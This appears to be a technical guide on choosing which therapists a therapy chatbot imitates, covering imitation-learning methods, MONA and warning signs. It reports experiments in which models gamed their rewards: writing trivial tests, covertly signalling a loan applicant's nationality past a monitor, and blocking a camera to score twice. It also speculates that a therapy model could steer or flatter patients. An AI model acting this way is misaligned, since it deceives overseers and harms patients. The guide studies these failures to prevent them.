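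Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone is trying to follow the same ideal policy and that less skilled people follow it less reliably. If π\*(*a* | *s*) is the ideal probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and there are K possible actions, a demonstrator with expertise ρ takes that action with probability

ρ π\*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − ρ)/K

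Someone with ρ = 1 acts ideally, and someone with ρ = 0 acts at random. The method finds the ideal policy and the levels of expertise that together best explain each person's actions.

When a robot arm had to place a nut on a rod, the method succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across different mixtures of human operators, compared with 61.6% for the best method that ignored who the operator was. On chess endgames, Beliaev and colleagues sorted players into five groups by rating, and the method ranked the groups correctly without seeing the ratings. The method can also combine demonstrators' strengths. With three simulated demonstrators, each expert at one of three tasks and almost random at the others, the learned policy scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

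The assumption about low skill fits therapy poorly because weak therapists don't reply at random. If most of them comfort an anxious client who should face his fear, the method will treat comfort as the ideal and give lower scores to the few who ask a challenging question. It measures agreement with other demonstrators, which is a good sign of skill only when demonstrators make different mistakes.

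*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows mistakes to have a pattern. It treats each person's behaviour as a mixture of one good policy and one worse policy, in unknown proportions. A program learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, then uses those predictions to infer which actions are good and how often each demonstrator takes them.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, with six demonstrators per task. When the share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, the program sorted good actions from bad almost perfectly. When every demonstrator was poor and the shares ranged only from 5% to 15%, between 43% and 79% of the actions it labelled good really were good. Therapists probably resemble this harder case in that they differ little from one another.

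The program also can't identify which of the two policies is the good one, so it sometimes mistakes the bad policy for the good one. Pan and colleagues solved this by asking an expert to check five actions, and found that checking one was usually enough. That works when an expert can recognise a good action on sight. In therapy the expert may not be able to, because a supportive remark and a flattering one may differ only in what the client needed.

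A second stage of training raised the share of correct labels to at least 88%. In that stage, the robot acts for itself and learns to earn the highest total score over time. A therapy model trained this way would no longer only imitate. It could raise its score by steering patients into conversations where high-scoring replies are easy to give, even though the score includes no patient outcomes.

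A third approach filters individual actions. In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, Grigsby and Qi (2021) estimated whether each recorded action was better than what the model would have done, and trained the model to imitate only those that were. When they also made training draw useful examples more often, their simulated robots learned expert behaviour from data in which poor actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1.

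Unlike the other two methods, this one requires outcome data. Grigsby and Qi also found that many actions had an estimated advantage so close to zero that whether the filter kept them depended on noise, and that the filter sometimes discarded 90% of the data. Both problems would be worse in therapy, where a single reply has a tiny effect on a result measured months later.

For now, these methods are most useful as a second opinion. If a therapist has excellent outcomes but ranks near the bottom on estimated expertise, reviewers should read more of that therapist's sessions. They may find manipulation or a better approach than other therapists use.

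### Step 6: freeze the selection

Before training starts, the developer should write down the outcome, the adjustment for case mix, the minimum caseload, the share of therapists kept and the final list of those therapists. The developer should also record how the model will choose its replies, because a model that always gives its most probable reply can turn a minority habit into a constant one.

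The purpose is to keep the model's results from influencing which therapists it imitates. A developer who keeps swapping therapists and retraining until the model's ratings improve is in effect choosing therapists by those ratings.

The developer can still remove a therapist after the freeze if someone finds manipulation in the transcripts, because that decision is based on what the therapist did. Removing a therapist because the model scored better without them is selection by the model's outcomes. A dated record makes it possible to tell the two kinds of removal apart later.

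### Step 7: test on outcomes that played no part in the selection

The developer's easiest test is to check how the chosen therapists do with new patients, which doesn't involve the model. The top quarter will have looked about 0.36 standard deviations better than average with the patients used to choose them, and should be about 0.22 better with the new ones.

The model needs to be tested on a different outcome, because a new sample of the same questionnaire can be inflated in the same way. In a coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model trained with ordinary RL earned high rewards by writing trivial tests for its own programs, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The version trained with their myopic method, MONA, earned less reward but did better on the separate tests, so a developer who looked only at reward would have chosen the worse model.

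For a therapy model, the separate tests could be how well patients function later, an independent clinician's interview, and whether patients seek treatment again within a year. The trial should compare a model trained on the selected therapists with the same model trained on therapists picked at random from the same pool.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, such a trial needs about 320 patients in each group. If the model gains only half of the therapists' advantage by imitating them, the difference is 0.11 and each group needs about 1,300. The Therabot trial had 210 participants in total. Many developers won't be able to afford a trial of this size, and they should say that they don't know whether selecting demonstrators improved their model.

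### Step 8: treat any re-selection on the model's results as outcome optimization

After release, the developer will have thousands of the model's own conversations, many with ratings or symptom scores attached. Training the model on the highest-scoring ones optimizes it for those scores, even though this may look like more of the same procedure. The developer should either use the safeguards appropriate to RL on patient outcomes or skip this training.

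Adding a small outcome reward to an imitation objective requires the same caution. Carey shows that if a training method can choose even one action that no demonstrator would take, the result could be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. This applies to many methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to people, because a large enough reward can outweigh a lack of resemblance.

To update the model, the developer can instead apply the same written rule to the human therapists' newer results and train a new model on those who qualify.

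### Adding approval of each reply

A developer may still want the model to become better than its demonstrators. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a way to do this that puts less pressure on the model to manipulate. It replaces later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful each action looks for the future.

Besides the coding task, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on loan decisions. A model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

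Under ordinary RL, the model learned to pass on an applicant's nationality covertly. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than it could have without information about nationality. The monitor almost never detected this. With MONA and the same rewards, the model scored about as high as possible without that information, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

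MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six sources, from safest to least safe. The table adds a therapy example for each.

| Source of approval | Example in therapy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Clinician approves replies that fit the treatment she would give | Rules out good plans she couldn't carry out |
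| Overseer predicts how useful the action is | Clinician approves replies she expects to help | Misses what she can't foresee |
| Stronger predictor | Prediction market on the patient's final score | Traders may bet that a trick will work |
| Simulation finished by the overseer | Clinician takes over with a simulated patient | Model can nudge her into completing a trick |
| Simulation finished by the model | Model treats a simulated patient to the end | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary RL |
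| Real result | Patient's final questionnaire | Same as ordinary RL |

The researchers demonstrated the danger of the fourth source. They scored each rewritten loan application by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking the result. The model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy responded to that signal. A therapy developer who scores replies by running the rest of the treatment on simulated patients could run into a similar problem.

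The overseer therefore has to learn about outcomes indirectly. Clinicians can learn from the human records that patients who keep avoiding gatherings tend to stay anxious, and approve replies accordingly, but they should not see how the model's own patient turned out. The developer could ask the therapists chosen in steps 1 to 5 to approve replies, although someone who treats patients well won't necessarily be good at judging another's replies.

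Hiring clinicians to approve every reply would be expensive, so developers will want to train a second model to imitate their approval. Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a simple version of this in the third of the original test settings, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original results, the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time under ordinary RL. Under MONA it never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

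When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, the best version still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Training was also very short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

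Critics of MONA argue that a model trained on approval will learn replies that look good to the judge but do little for the patient. Defenders answer that the alternative is to judge the result of weeks of treatment, and that people judge a single reply more reliably. This defence is convincing about long schemes but not about a single flattering reply, which a clinician reading quickly may approve. Other critics expect developers to notice most long-term problems and fix them one by one, which would make MONA's loss of performance hard to justify.

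Farquhar and colleagues partly agreed with that last point. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and the monitor can't be trusted to catch them all. A chatbot that treats vulnerable people fits that description well.

### Signs that the procedure has gone wrong

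Several warning signs appear before any patient meets the model:

- **The chosen therapists' lead nearly vanishes with new patients.** Luck played a larger part than the developer assumed, or therapists differ less.
- **The lead doesn't shrink at all.** In the example it should fall from 0.36 to about 0.22. If it stays at 0.36, the therapists may be getting easier patients year after year.
- **The chosen therapists have unusually many dropouts, referrals or missing scores.** There can be good reasons for this. Janse and colleagues didn't know why patients in their study had left or been referred, so the developer should ask before removing anyone.
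- **Blind reviewers reject more of the chosen therapists than of the others.** The outcome is probably rewarding something that clinicians consider bad practice.
- **The list changes a lot when the developer switches to another reasonable outcome.** The selection may then depend more on the measure than on general skill.

Others appear only once the model is in use:

- **Last-session scores improve but follow-up scores and functioning don't.** The model may be improving patients' answers without improving their lives.
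- **The model clearly beats all its demonstrators on the score used to select them.** It may have combined their strengths, but the developer should check whether its own results have leaked into the training.
- **The model treats dependent or trusting patients differently from others, in ways the therapists didn't.** Selection may have picked out tactics that work on those patients.
- **Clinicians can't explain why the highest-scoring replies are good.** The developer should stop using the score until they can.
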